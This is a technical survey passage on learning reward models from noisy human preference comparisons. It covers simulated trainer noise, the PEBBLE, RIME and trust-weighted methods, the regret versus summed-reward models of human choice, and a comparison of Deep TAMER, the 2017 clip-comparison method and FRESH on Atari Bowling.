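This is the Bradley–Terry model with two additional parameters, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The trainer picks the clip with the higher score more reliably as $\beta$ increases, and answers at random when $\beta = 0$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, early steps count for less than late ones. In the table, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the clips' true total rewards, without this weighting.

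| Trainer | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher total | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$ |
| Random | Prefers clip 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$ | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistaken | Reverses the perfect answer with probability $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
| Short-sighted | Picks the clip with the higher $S$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if $\max(R_1,R_2) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$ | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ |
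| Indifferent | Declares a tie if $\lvert R_1-R_2\rvert < \delta_{\text{equal}}$ | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ |

The random trainer makes most of its errors on close pairs, while the mistaken trainer gets one pair in ten wrong, no matter how obvious the answer is. That is twice the error rate that Christiano and colleagues' correction allows for on obvious pairs.

The short-sighted trainer gives the most weight to rewards near the end of a clip. Suppose one clip earns 5 points ten steps before its end and another earns 3 points on its last step. The first clip's score is discounted to $5 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 1.7$, so this trainer wrongly prefers the second. Unlike the mistaken trainer's errors, this one recurs every time the trainer is shown the same pair.

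### What each trainer did to PEBBLE

Lee and colleagues tested PrefPPO, their version of the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, and PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel had introduced the same year. Before the trainer compares any clips, PEBBLE's agent explores with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so the first clips already show varied behaviour. The agent then learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step.

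PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most tasks, especially with the robot arm. Both learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and indifferent trainers, but often did poorly with the mistaken and random ones. The random trainer's answers follow exactly the formula that both methods use to fit the reward model. Its errors still make learning harder, because each answer contains less information than a perfect one.

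*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later reported PEBBLE's scores with four of the trainers, averaged over five runs. The maximum score on the walking tasks is about 1,000, and scores on the arm tasks are the percentage of successful attempts.

| Trainer | Walker (two legs) | Quadruped (four legs) | Press a button | Use a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100 | 37 |
| Indifferent | 931 | 743 | 100 | 53 |
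| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100 | 55 |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8 | 48 |

With a trainer who reversed 10 per cent of answers, PEBBLE scored 749 on Walker and 93 on the button task.

Surprisingly, the perfect trainer was not the best one. Runs varied so much on Quadruped and the hammer task that the differences there could be due to chance, but Lee and colleagues also found that ties and skipped questions helped on Quadruped. A likely reason is that the perfect trainer always picks a winner, even if the clips differ by a hundredth of a point. The reward model then treats this trivial difference as a large one, whereas a tie correctly trains it to rate the clips about equally.

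Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagree also worked better here than in the 2017 and 2018 experiments. On Quadruped, PEBBLE did better with these pairs than with random ones, even though the indifferent trainer judged more of them to be ties.

### RIME leaves out some labels and reverses others

RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, tries to identify incorrect labels. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual exceptions. If a partly trained reward model's prediction differs strongly from a label, that label is more likely than most to be a mistake.

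The program measures disagreement by the label's loss. If the trainer picks one of the clips, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to that choice. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong one. The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

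$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

For $\rho = 0.2$ this is about 1.7. In practice, the program doesn't know which labels are correct, so it sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the previous update. It also adds a safety margin:

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta_t$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of the simulated trainers) is a multiplier that falls from 3 to 1 during training. The margin is needed because an improving agent keeps reaching new situations, where the model may have a high loss even on correct labels.

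At each update of the reward model, the program sorts the labels:

1. If the loss is below $\tau$, it trains on the label as it stands.
2. If the loss is above $3\ln 10 \approx 6.9$, it reverses the label and trains on the opposite answer. This happens when the model gave the trainer's choice a probability below 1 in 1,000.
3. If the loss lies between the two thresholds, it leaves the label out of this update.

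With $\rho = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, the program at first accepts any choice that the model gives a probability of at least 4 per cent. This minimum rises to 11 per cent by the end of the schedule.

When a label contradicts a very confident prediction, Christiano and colleagues' correction almost ignores the label, whereas RIME reverses it and uses it as evidence for the prediction. Reversing the label makes fuller use of the trainer's work if the model is right, but if the model is confidently wrong and the label was correct, it reinforces the error.

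The filter therefore needs a reasonable reward model from the start. PEBBLE begins with a random one after the exploration phase and also discards its Q-network. RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward, then keeps the model, the Q-network and the policy when the comparisons begin. The exploration reward has little to do with what the trainer wants, so much of the benefit may come from the smoother transition between the two phases. With 30 per cent of labels wrong, PEBBLE scored 431 on Walker. Adding only the filter and reversal raised this to 457, adding only the new starting point raised it to 483, and adding all of them raised it to 741.

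### Results at 10, 20 and 30 per cent

Cheng and colleagues reversed a random share of a perfect trainer's answers. Their main comparison covered six tasks at five error rates, with ten runs each. Averaged over the error rates, RIME scored 838 on Walker and PEBBLE scored 692. On the button task, RIME succeeded 86 per cent of the time and PEBBLE 50 per cent. The two methods were equal on Cheetah, a task with a running robot.

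However, the experiments with higher error rates allowed two to four times as many comparisons. The first three columns of figures below show RIME's results when the number of comparisons stayed the same, and the last two show the effect of doubling it.

| Task | RIME, 10% wrong | RIME, 20% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong, double | PEBBLE, 30% wrong, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (500 comparisons) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 | 431 |
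| Quadruped (2,000) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 | 125 |
| Press a button (10,000) | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 | 80.0 | 22.0 |

RIME tolerates 20 per cent wrong labels fairly well, but at 30 per cent it also needs more labels. On Walker with 30 per cent of labels wrong, RIME with 500 comparisons did only slightly better than PEBBLE with 1,000.

Methods designed to need few comparisons were less robust. One of them, SURF, creates extra training examples by having the reward model label pairs that no trainer has seen. It averaged only 211 on Walker, perhaps because it multiplies the reward model's errors. Both Cheng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found that label smoothing, a standard technique that replaces a definite label with a slightly uncertain one, hardly helped.

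Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a one-legged robot. The students knew only that the aim was a backflip. Almost 40 per cent of their answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. With just 100 comparisons, RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and did much better than PEBBLE. RIME coped badly with 30 per cent of random errors elsewhere, so many of these disagreements were probably harmless. The students may have disagreed with the reward function mainly on clips that were about equally good, or they may have had a different idea of a good backflip.

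RIME's filter also fails to detect arbitrary choices between clips that should have been tied, though it can detect wrong answers to easy comparisons. This would matter in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where trainers often have to compare two clips without any reward. If a trainer picks a winner anyway, a good reward model still gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred, so the loss on the false preference is 0.69. This is well below the thresholds in the example above, so the program would train on the label.

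### Errors that depend on what the clips show

The tests of RIME described so far, apart from the one with the students, mostly involved errors that were equally likely on every pair. Suppose a simulated trainer in a walking task gets one answer in five wrong at random. About four out of five labels are then right for any kind of movement, so the model learns the correct pattern and the filter can detect the wrong labels by their high loss. If the trainer instead mistakes wild leg movements for progress, it gets every pair that contains them wrong. Even if this affects only one pair in five, nearly all the labels for such clips are wrong in the same direction. The model learns that wild movements are good, its loss on the wrong labels is small, and the filter keeps them. The filter may even reject the few correct labels.

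Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors of this general kind. If $P^*$ is the probability that a perfect trainer prefers clip 1, their imperfect trainer prefers it with probability

$$P^*\,(1-N) + (1-P^*)\,N$$

where $N$ is the chance of an error. For random errors, $N$ is the same for every pair. In the new tests it depends on the pair:

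- *Similar clips.* The trainer errs more often the more alike the clips are. Li and colleagues measured likeness either directly from the recorded states and actions or after a neural network had compressed each clip.
- *Different forces.* The chance of an error depends on how much the forces in the robot's joints differ between the clips, because violent movements can look unstable and confuse a trainer.
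- *Close predictions.* The trainer errs on the pairs to which the current reward model gives the most similar totals. These pairs change as the model learns.
- *Combinations.* The trainer errs on pairs that score highly on a weighted mix of close predictions and one of the other criteria.

The table shows RIME's average score over five runs. The overall share of wrong labels is the same within each column, and lower scores mean the errors did more harm.

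| Where the errors fall | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similar clips (direct measure) | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Different forces | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Close predictions | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Similar clips and close predictions | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |

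At an error rate of 10 per cent, RIME did worse in 20 of the full study's 24 combinations of task and error type than it did with random errors. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Quadruped, for example, the score with random errors was 575, with a standard deviation of 270. The evidence is stronger on Cheetah, where, at an error rate of 30 per cent, errors on close predictions cut the score from 473 to 182.

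On Walker with a 30 per cent error rate, however, RIME did better with most types of structured error than with random errors. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can easily detect errors that always accompany large forces. They also note that a wrong answer about two similar clips does little damage, because such clips should usually receive similar rewards.

The filter cannot detect a wrong label when the model gives both clips about the same total, because the loss on either answer is then close to 0.69. These are often the pairs that could teach the model the most. Li and colleagues found that methods without any filter frequently did better than RIME. RIME did not come first in 94 per cent of the comparisons on Cheetah, 63 per cent on Walker and 56 per cent on Quadruped. RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where its reward models disagree, tended to be the most stable.

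In another experiment, *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input, compared pictures from two tasks. In the simpler task, the agent balances a pole on a cart. The smallest model got 46 per cent of its comparisons wrong, yet the agent scored −201, where zero is best. With random errors at the same rate, it scored −2,237. The model had made most of its mistakes on nearly identical images. A larger model got only 7 per cent of its comparisons wrong, but the agent scored −158, worse than the −22 it scored with random errors at that rate. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once, so the second result may be due to chance. Still, the error rate alone is clearly a poor guide to how much harm the errors do.

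Nobody has shown that people's errors follow any of these formulas. Li and colleagues left studies with human trainers to future work.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a trainer

RIME evaluates each label separately, without considering who gave it. If several trainers take part, a program can also learn from each trainer's whole record. A contractor who misreads the instructions and always picks the worse clip gives as much information as a perfect trainer, provided the program reverses the answers.

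Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, gave each trainer $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and learned it together with the reward model. Trainer $k$ prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are now the totals that the reward model predicts. If clip 1's total is higher by 2, a trainer with a trust of 1 prefers it with probability 0.88. A trainer with zero trust prefers either clip equally often, and one with a trust of −1 prefers clip 1 with probability 0.12.

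Training raises a trainer's trust value when they choose the clip with the higher predicted total and lowers it when they choose the other. For someone who answers at random, these changes roughly cancel, so their trust tends to stay near zero. If someone is consistently wrong, their trust becomes negative, and the program then learns from the opposite of their answers. To suppress random trainers quickly, the program makes a label's influence roughly proportional to the square of the trust value, so a trainer with a trust of 0.3 has about 9 per cent as much influence as one with a trust of 1. The trainers don't have to judge the same pairs, since all their answers help to fit one shared reward model.

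The formula depends only on the product of trust and reward, so reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted answers unchanged. Suppose three trainers prefer a robot that walks and one prefers a robot that falls. Their answers fit equally well if walking is good and the fourth trainer is always wrong, or if falling is good and the first three are always wrong. More comparisons from the same four people can't show which explanation is right.

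Hosseini and colleagues settle it through how they start training. Every trainer begins with the same trust and every clip with a predicted reward of zero, so the first update works like a majority vote. Once the reward leans in one direction, the trust values shift to match and reinforce it. The table shows how often this produced a reward with the right sign in 200 simulated runs, compared with starting from a large random reward.

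| Four trainers | Zero reward at the start | Large random reward at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one always wrong | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three always wrong | 0% | 62.5% |

If most trainers are consistently wrong, the method reliably learns the opposite of the intended reward and treats the reliable ones as unreliable. Trainers who answer at random barely affect the vote, so reliable trainers only have to outnumber those who are consistently wrong. In simulations with ten trainers, the method got the sign of the reward right about 99 per cent of the time when they did, and about half the time when the two groups were equal in size.

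When the majority is dishonest, choosing the right sign requires outside information, which Hosseini and colleagues leave to future work. A few comparisons with known answers might be enough. In Atari games, these could come from pairs of clips with very different scores, or from Ibarz and colleagues' automatic labels, which always rank an expert's clip above a beginner's.

With three reliable trainers and one who was always wrong, the new method swept an object into a hole in about 85 per cent of attempts. RIME succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE almost never. On Cheetah the new method scored about 800 and RIME 570. The advantage was smaller when the fourth trainer answered at random. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RIME, because only the new method used the trainers' identities. Without them, one trainer who always answers wrongly looks much like a random error rate of 25 per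 cent when each trainer judges a random selection of pairs.

A consistently wrong trainer can be more useful than a random one. In a test on Walker with 500 comparisons, the agent scored 533 with two reliable trainers, two random ones and one who was always wrong. When a third random trainer replaced the one who was always wrong, the score fell to 263.

However, the method assigns each trainer a single trust value for all situations, so it can't represent a trainer who judges walking well but gets every fall wrong. It also doesn't detect errors that all trainers share, because it gives higher trust values to trainers who agree with each other.

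### When most human labels contradict the benchmark

All of these error rates are measured against reference answers. In simulations those answers are correct by design, but for human labels they may not be. Two data sets in which people compared clips of a simulated hand handling a pen may be an example. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* describes their labels as exceptionally noisy because 60 per cent in one set and 55 per cent in the other contradict the benchmark's reward.

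Carelessness alone can't easily explain these figures. A trainer who ignores the clips and answers at random contradicts the reward about 50 per cent of the time, and one who sometimes pays attention and judges by the same standard as the reward contradicts it less often. Chance could push the rate above 50 per cent in a small sample. A set of 100 random answers has 60 or more contradictions about 3 per cent of the time, while a set of 1,000 has 550 or more about 0.1 per cent of the time.

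A rate above 50 per cent therefore suggests that something pushed the answers away from the benchmark. People may have judged by another standard, for example by preferring a hand that holds the pen steadily over one that turns it quickly towards the target. The reward may also count things that are hard to see in a short clip. Or people may have misunderstood the task, which is the only one of these explanations that would clearly be label noise.

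The agents' performance is weak evidence for the same conclusion. When the researchers reversed labels at random in the Quadruped tasks, all the methods they tested got worse as the error rate approached 50 per cent. Yet their own method scored 70 and 89 with the two sets of pen labels. Training on the pen tasks also included some imitation of the recorded behaviour, though, so imitation may explain part of the agent's success.

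Comparing people's labels with each other gives an estimate of their error rate without a reference. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites a disagreement rate of about 25 per cent between human labellers, from research on language models. If two people make independent errors at the same rate $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so 25 per cent disagreement implies that each has an error rate of about 15 per cent. This estimate is too low if they make some of the same errors, and too high if some of their disagreements come from wanting different things.

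Asking the same person the same question twice would help distinguish careless answers from those based on a different standard. Someone who answers at random gives the same answer only about half the time, while someone who consistently prefers steady play repeats their answer, no matter how often their answers differ from the benchmark.

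## From 2022: Whether comparisons express reward or regret

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that a trainer prefers the clip with more reward. If people judge by a different standard, these methods treat many deliberate choices as mistakes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued that people tend to prefer the clip with the better decisions, even if those decisions haven't led to reward by the end of the clip. Their group included both developers of TAMER.

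### Two formulas for one choice

The *summed-reward model* is the Bradley–Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used, without their correction for random answers. In this model, the trainer's choice depends only on $R_1-R_2$, the difference between the total rewards in the two clips.

The *regret model* replaces the totals with a measure of how far the play falls short of the best possible play. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that perfect play would earn from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ and playing perfectly afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum of what each action gives away:

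$$G = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The trainer then prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_2-G_1)}}$$

so that lower regret makes a clip more attractive. The regret of one step is the negative of its *optimal advantage*, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. COACH also interprets feedback as advantage, but compares an action with the agent's current policy. Here the comparison is with perfect play, so an action's regret stays the same as the agent improves.

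If the game involves no chance and future rewards count in full, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals the reward of the step plus $V^*(s_{t+1})$. The values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

$$G = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

The regret model therefore depends on the reward in the clip and the agent's starting and ending positions. In games of chance, only the first formula for regret separates decisions from luck. A winning lottery ticket brings a large reward, but buying it still has positive regret if tickets cost more than they pay out on average.

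### A perfect throw against three fallen pins

Suppose a turn of Bowling is one throw, points count as soon as the pins fall, and perfect play would earn 10 points this turn and 80 in the rest of the game. Two clips of equal length start before the throw. In clip A, the player takes aim and releases the ball perfectly just before the clip ends. In clip B, the player throws at once and knocks down three pins.

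| Clip | Value at the start | Points in the clip | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: perfect release, no points yet | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| B: poor throw, three pins | 90 | 3 | 80 | 7 |

Under the summed-reward model, the trainer prefers the perfect throw with a probability of only 0.05. Under the regret model, the probability is 0.999.

The result depends on where the clips begin. If clip B starts when the ball is already rolling towards the three pins, its starting value is 83 and its regret is zero, because the mistake came before the clip. The regret model then predicts an even split between A and B. Such clips would be common at the 1.7-second length used in the Atari experiments, since the pins fall 2 to 4 seconds after a throw.

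### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a van across a 10-by-10 grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the game. They lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. They also gained a point for hitting a coin and lost one for hitting a roadblock. Participants learned these rules by playing, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long.

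Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. The results therefore reflect fairly attentive trainers who understood the task.

The table shows how well each model predicted people's choices. The last column converts the average loss into the typical probability the model assigned to a person's actual choice.

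| Model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs of clips for which the two models predict different choices, so these figures may not reflect either model's accuracy on typical pairs.

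More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in total reward. Among these, people's choices still depended on how much the van's prospects improved or worsened during the clip (rank correlation of at least 0.3), which the summed-reward model can't explain.

Knox and colleagues also used the comparisons to learn reward functions and checked how well an agent would drive with each. With batches of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. However, they had collected 375 of the comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, which led to worse driving than choosing moves at random when those comparisons were left out.

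### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues asked which model describes people, and also which one people *should* follow if the aim is to learn from them. They call a model *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons that follow it are always enough to recover the best policies. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, assuming that every possible pair of clips of a given length appears infinitely often and that the program finds the reward function that best fits the answers.

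The trainer may make random mistakes, provided that they choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time and choose equally often between clips with equal regret. The most preferred clips are then exactly those with zero regret, which contain only optimal actions. Together, these clips show which actions are best in every state. A trainer who consistently misjudges some action breaks the condition, so the proof does not cover systematic bias.

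The summed-reward model isn't identifiable in three situations:

- *The trainer makes no mistakes.* Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking, but wouldn't be if the prize were 9. In both cases an error-free trainer ranks the win above the safe action and the loss below it, so the comparisons can't show whether to gamble.
- *The game can end at different times.* Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, and shifting it can make an agent avoid the end or rush towards it.
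- *Each clip lasts only one step.* The comparisons then contain no information about the discount factor.

In the gambling example, a trainer following the summed-reward formula mistakenly picks the safe action over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. With unlimited data, a program could work out the prize from these rates. But this works only if people's mistakes follow the formula precisely, and a trainer who sometimes presses the wrong key would hide the difference completely. Under the regret model, the ranking alone is enough to tell the two prizes apart, because both outcomes of the gamble beat the safe action if the prize is 11 and lose to it if the prize is 9.

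### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation for why Christiano and colleagues could get good results with the summed-reward formula even if people judge by regret. In both the reward and regret models, a clip's score is a sum of one number per step. The usual program fits these numbers to the trainer's choices, whatever the numbers measure. If the choices follow regret, the program learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which its designers call a reward.

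In the earlier example, moving up is worth 8 points to the bowler, firing 6, and each of the other two actions 5. If these values assume perfect play afterwards, the optimal advantages are 0, −2, −3 and −3. An agent can act *greedily*, meaning that it takes the action with the highest advantage. If the program has learned the advantages exactly, this action is always right, and the agent needs no further reinforcement learning.

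Treating exact advantages as rewards leads to the same behaviour. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so an agent can collect at most 0, which it does by choosing the best action every time. This is true for any discount factor.

Using the optimal advantage as the reward can even make learning easier. It is equivalent to adding potential-based rewards to the true reward, with $V^*$ as the potential, so the agent learns about a mistake immediately instead of when the points arrive. In 100 simulated grids, Q-learning needed less experience with learned advantages than with the true reward.

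An agent that adds up the learned numbers as rewards can go wrong if they are all off by even a small constant, which the comparisons can't rule out. If the numbers are 0.5 too high, the best action in each state earns 0.5, so the agent can gain by never finishing the game. If they are 0.5 too low, every step earns −0.5 or less, so the agent may end the game as soon as possible, even by losing. A greedy agent isn't affected, because a constant doesn't change which action has the highest number.

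Knox and colleagues compared the two uses in 1,080 runs on small grids, using comparisons that the regret model generated. The scores differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict the better use from whether the agent could earn a positive total by going in a loop and whether the best policy was to finish the game.

They also found that letting clips continue after the game has ended, with a reward of zero for the extra steps, partly fixes the problem. This brings the number for the best action in each state closer to zero. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by hiding the ends of games.

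The explanation applies only loosely to the 2017 Atari experiments. Their reward model received screens but not the agent's action, so it could learn an action's advantage only as far as the screens showed what the agent had done. This also meant that an agent couldn't use the model to choose the action with the highest predicted reward without first predicting the screen each action would lead to.

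### TAMER's agent again

An agent that acts greedily on learned advantages works almost exactly like a TAMER agent, which acts greedily on predicted ratings. Knox and Stone argued for a zero discount factor because a trainer's judgement already includes the trainer's forecast. The regret model extends this argument from ratings to comparisons, and the van experiment provides some human evidence for the model.

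The two lines of work also share a failure. In the 2023 paper's terms, Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents went in circles because the number assigned to the best action was above zero in too many states. With exact optimal advantages, the agents would have gained nothing by circling.

When something blocked the usual path, some of Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents worked out a detour. A greedy agent can't do this, because an advantage is only valid for the game in which the trainer judged it.

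Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers fit a function to people's choices between single replies, then train the chatbot to maximise it one reply at a time, as if the discount factor were zero. This is hard to justify in a long conversation if the function is a reward, but it makes sense if the function is an optimal advantage. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly uses regret to train language models.

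### Can trainers learn to follow a model?

Researchers can also keep the formula and try to get people's preferences to fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the van task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They steered some participants towards summed reward and others towards regret, and compared both with a control group.

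In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's total reward or its regret. In another, participants learned to calculate total reward or regret and practised with feedback before comparing clips without help. A variation taught participants with the van and then tested them on a spaceship game with different rewards. The last experiment in the table changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

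The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each model's prediction, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Method | People per group | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Teach it, then change the game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
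| Change the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

All the increases are statistically significant, but the two small decreases are not. Showing the number isn't possible in practice, since it requires the reward function that the program is supposed to learn. Teaching is possible but takes time. Changing the question requires nothing extra, and it moved people about 10 percentage points towards summed reward.

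In all four control groups, choices matched regret more often than summed reward. This supports the earlier finding with new participants and extends it to the spaceship game. With the neutral question in the last row, about 45 per cent of choices didn't match summed reward, but only 30 per cent didn't match regret. Pairs with equal summed reward may account for part of the difference. Counting every mismatch with summed reward as a mistake would therefore greatly overestimate label noise.

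Teaching people to judge by regret had no effect in the spaceship game, perhaps because they were tired. They found it harder to concentrate than people taught to add up rewards, although they agreed more with the rule they had been taught. They also had less room to improve, because the control group already tended to judge by regret.

People who had learned to judge van clips by total reward followed the rule well, but the reward functions learned from their choices were comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed-reward model's identifiability problem. In the other experiments in the table, steering people toward a preference model generally led to better reward functions.

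The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the van task with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with. They wanted people to take luck into account, but the only significant shift was towards regret, which ignores luck.

These results suggest that Christiano and colleagues' instruction to judge only what happens in the clip probably moved their contractors only part of the way towards judging clips by summed reward. Even when the researchers asked about immediate outcomes, the van's prospects at the end of a clip influenced people's choices. However, the samples were small, and the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the question experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention.

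### The case for adding up rewards

The summed-reward model is much easier to compute because a program only has to add up the predicted rewards in each clip. To compute regret, it also has to calculate how well a perfect player would do, which depends on the reward model. In principle, the program would have to solve the game again every time the reward model is updated, and solving an Atari game once could take 50 million steps of play.

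In the van task, Knox and colleagues described the reward with six features, such as coins and brick surfaces, and calculated in advance how much of each feature various policies would collect. The program could then use these totals to quickly estimate the best return for any set of reward values. Learning was still slower than with summed reward, and the loss was unstable. Atari screens don't come with a short list of features, and the researchers left deep learning to future work.

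Newer methods weaken this argument. *Contrastive preference learning*, which *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses, starts from the regret model but fits a policy directly to the comparisons, so it doesn't need to learn a reward model or solve the game.

There is also practical evidence for the simpler model. It worked in several Atari games, and in the van task it did about as well as the regret model with enough comparisons of the right kind. If the 2023 explanation is correct, designers can often use the summed-reward formula successfully even when trainers judge by regret, as long as they deal with the ends of games.

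*SP3O* (2026) raises another objection, that the regret model assumes trainers can estimate the advantage of each action. It proposes a compromise that accounts for the value of a clip's last state and action but requires less knowledge of the game. Knox and colleagues accept that people can't always recognise the best play, and designed the van task so that bad moves were easy to spot but perfect ones were not.

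The contractors in the Atari experiments had played each game for only five minutes. Trainers who judge a clip by the points scored can give useful answers even if they are wrong about strategy. For example, a trainer who believes that spin spoils a bowling throw can still prefer a clip in which a spinning throw knocks down ten pins. If the same trainer judges the player's decisions instead, they may rate that clip lower, and the program would then learn their mistaken belief.

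## 2020–2026: Ratings, comparisons and FRESH labels side by side

Trainers can judge what happened in the game or how well the agent chose, and the three Atari methods combine these judgments differently. In Bowling, Deep TAMER's trainers could wait for the pins to fall before pressing a key. The contractors in the 2017 comparison experiments were told to judge only the events in a clip. With FRESH, trainers judge whether an action was good. The table lists the other main differences.

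| | Deep TAMER | Compared clips (2017) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the trainer judges | The agent's live play | Which of two 1.7-second clips is better | Single actions and states in a recorded game |
| Amount of feedback | About 1,000 ratings in 15 minutes | 5,500 comparisons in roughly 5 hours | 500 labels (Bowling) or 5,000 (Skiing) at the start, then more every 30 games |
| The game's own reward | Not used | Not used | Clipped, then added to the trainer's bonus |
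| Delay | Spreads each rating over the previous 0.2 to 4 seconds | No reaction delay, but a clip may end before the result | No reaction delay, and the trainer can watch in slow motion |
| Random mistakes | Rely on averaging | Averaging, and an assumed 10% of random answers | Rely on averaging |
| Old judgements | Keeps all of them | Keeps the latest 3,000 | Keeps all of them |
| Uncertain predictions | Treats them like any others | Averages three models and asks about pairs on which they disagree | Averages ten heads and withholds the bonus if they disagree too much |
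| What the agent maximises | The predicted rating of its next action | The discounted sum of predicted rewards | The discounted sum of game reward and bonuses |

The methods also need different equipment. Christiano and colleagues thought it infeasible to train Atari agents only while a person is giving feedback, because a good policy can take thousands of hours of play. Deep TAMER trained an agent this way in 15 minutes, though in a game with few decisions. Warnell and colleagues objected that the comparison method needs powerful hardware to run about 10 million simulator steps during the training session. Deep TAMER ran on a computer a consumer might own. It needed a simulator only before the session, to train its encoder, so it would be easier to use with a real robot, which can't play thousands of games in the background.

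### One bad throw

Suppose the bowler walks too far down the lane, releases the ball and knocks down only three pins.

A Deep TAMER trainer sees the three pins fall and presses the disapproval key three seconds after the release. The program spreads this rating over 76 steps, about 56 of which come after the release, when the ball is rolling and the agent is mostly standing still. This lowers the predicted ratings of "fire" in that position, of the moves down the lane and of the harmless waiting. Once "fire" has a lower predicted rating than "up", the agent moves up the next time it stands there.

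Christiano and colleagues didn't test Bowling, but their method would handle the throw differently. Trainers compare clips covering about half a per cent of the agent's play, so they would never see most bad throws. If they saw this one, they would probably rate a clip of the release alone as equal to clips of most other releases, but they would prefer a clip of eight pins falling to a later clip of this throw knocking down three. The reward model would then learn to assign higher rewards to screens with many falling pins. The agent still has to learn where to stand by reinforcement learning, but the reward now arrives about 45 steps after the release and, with a discount factor of 0.99, keeps 64 per cent of its value.

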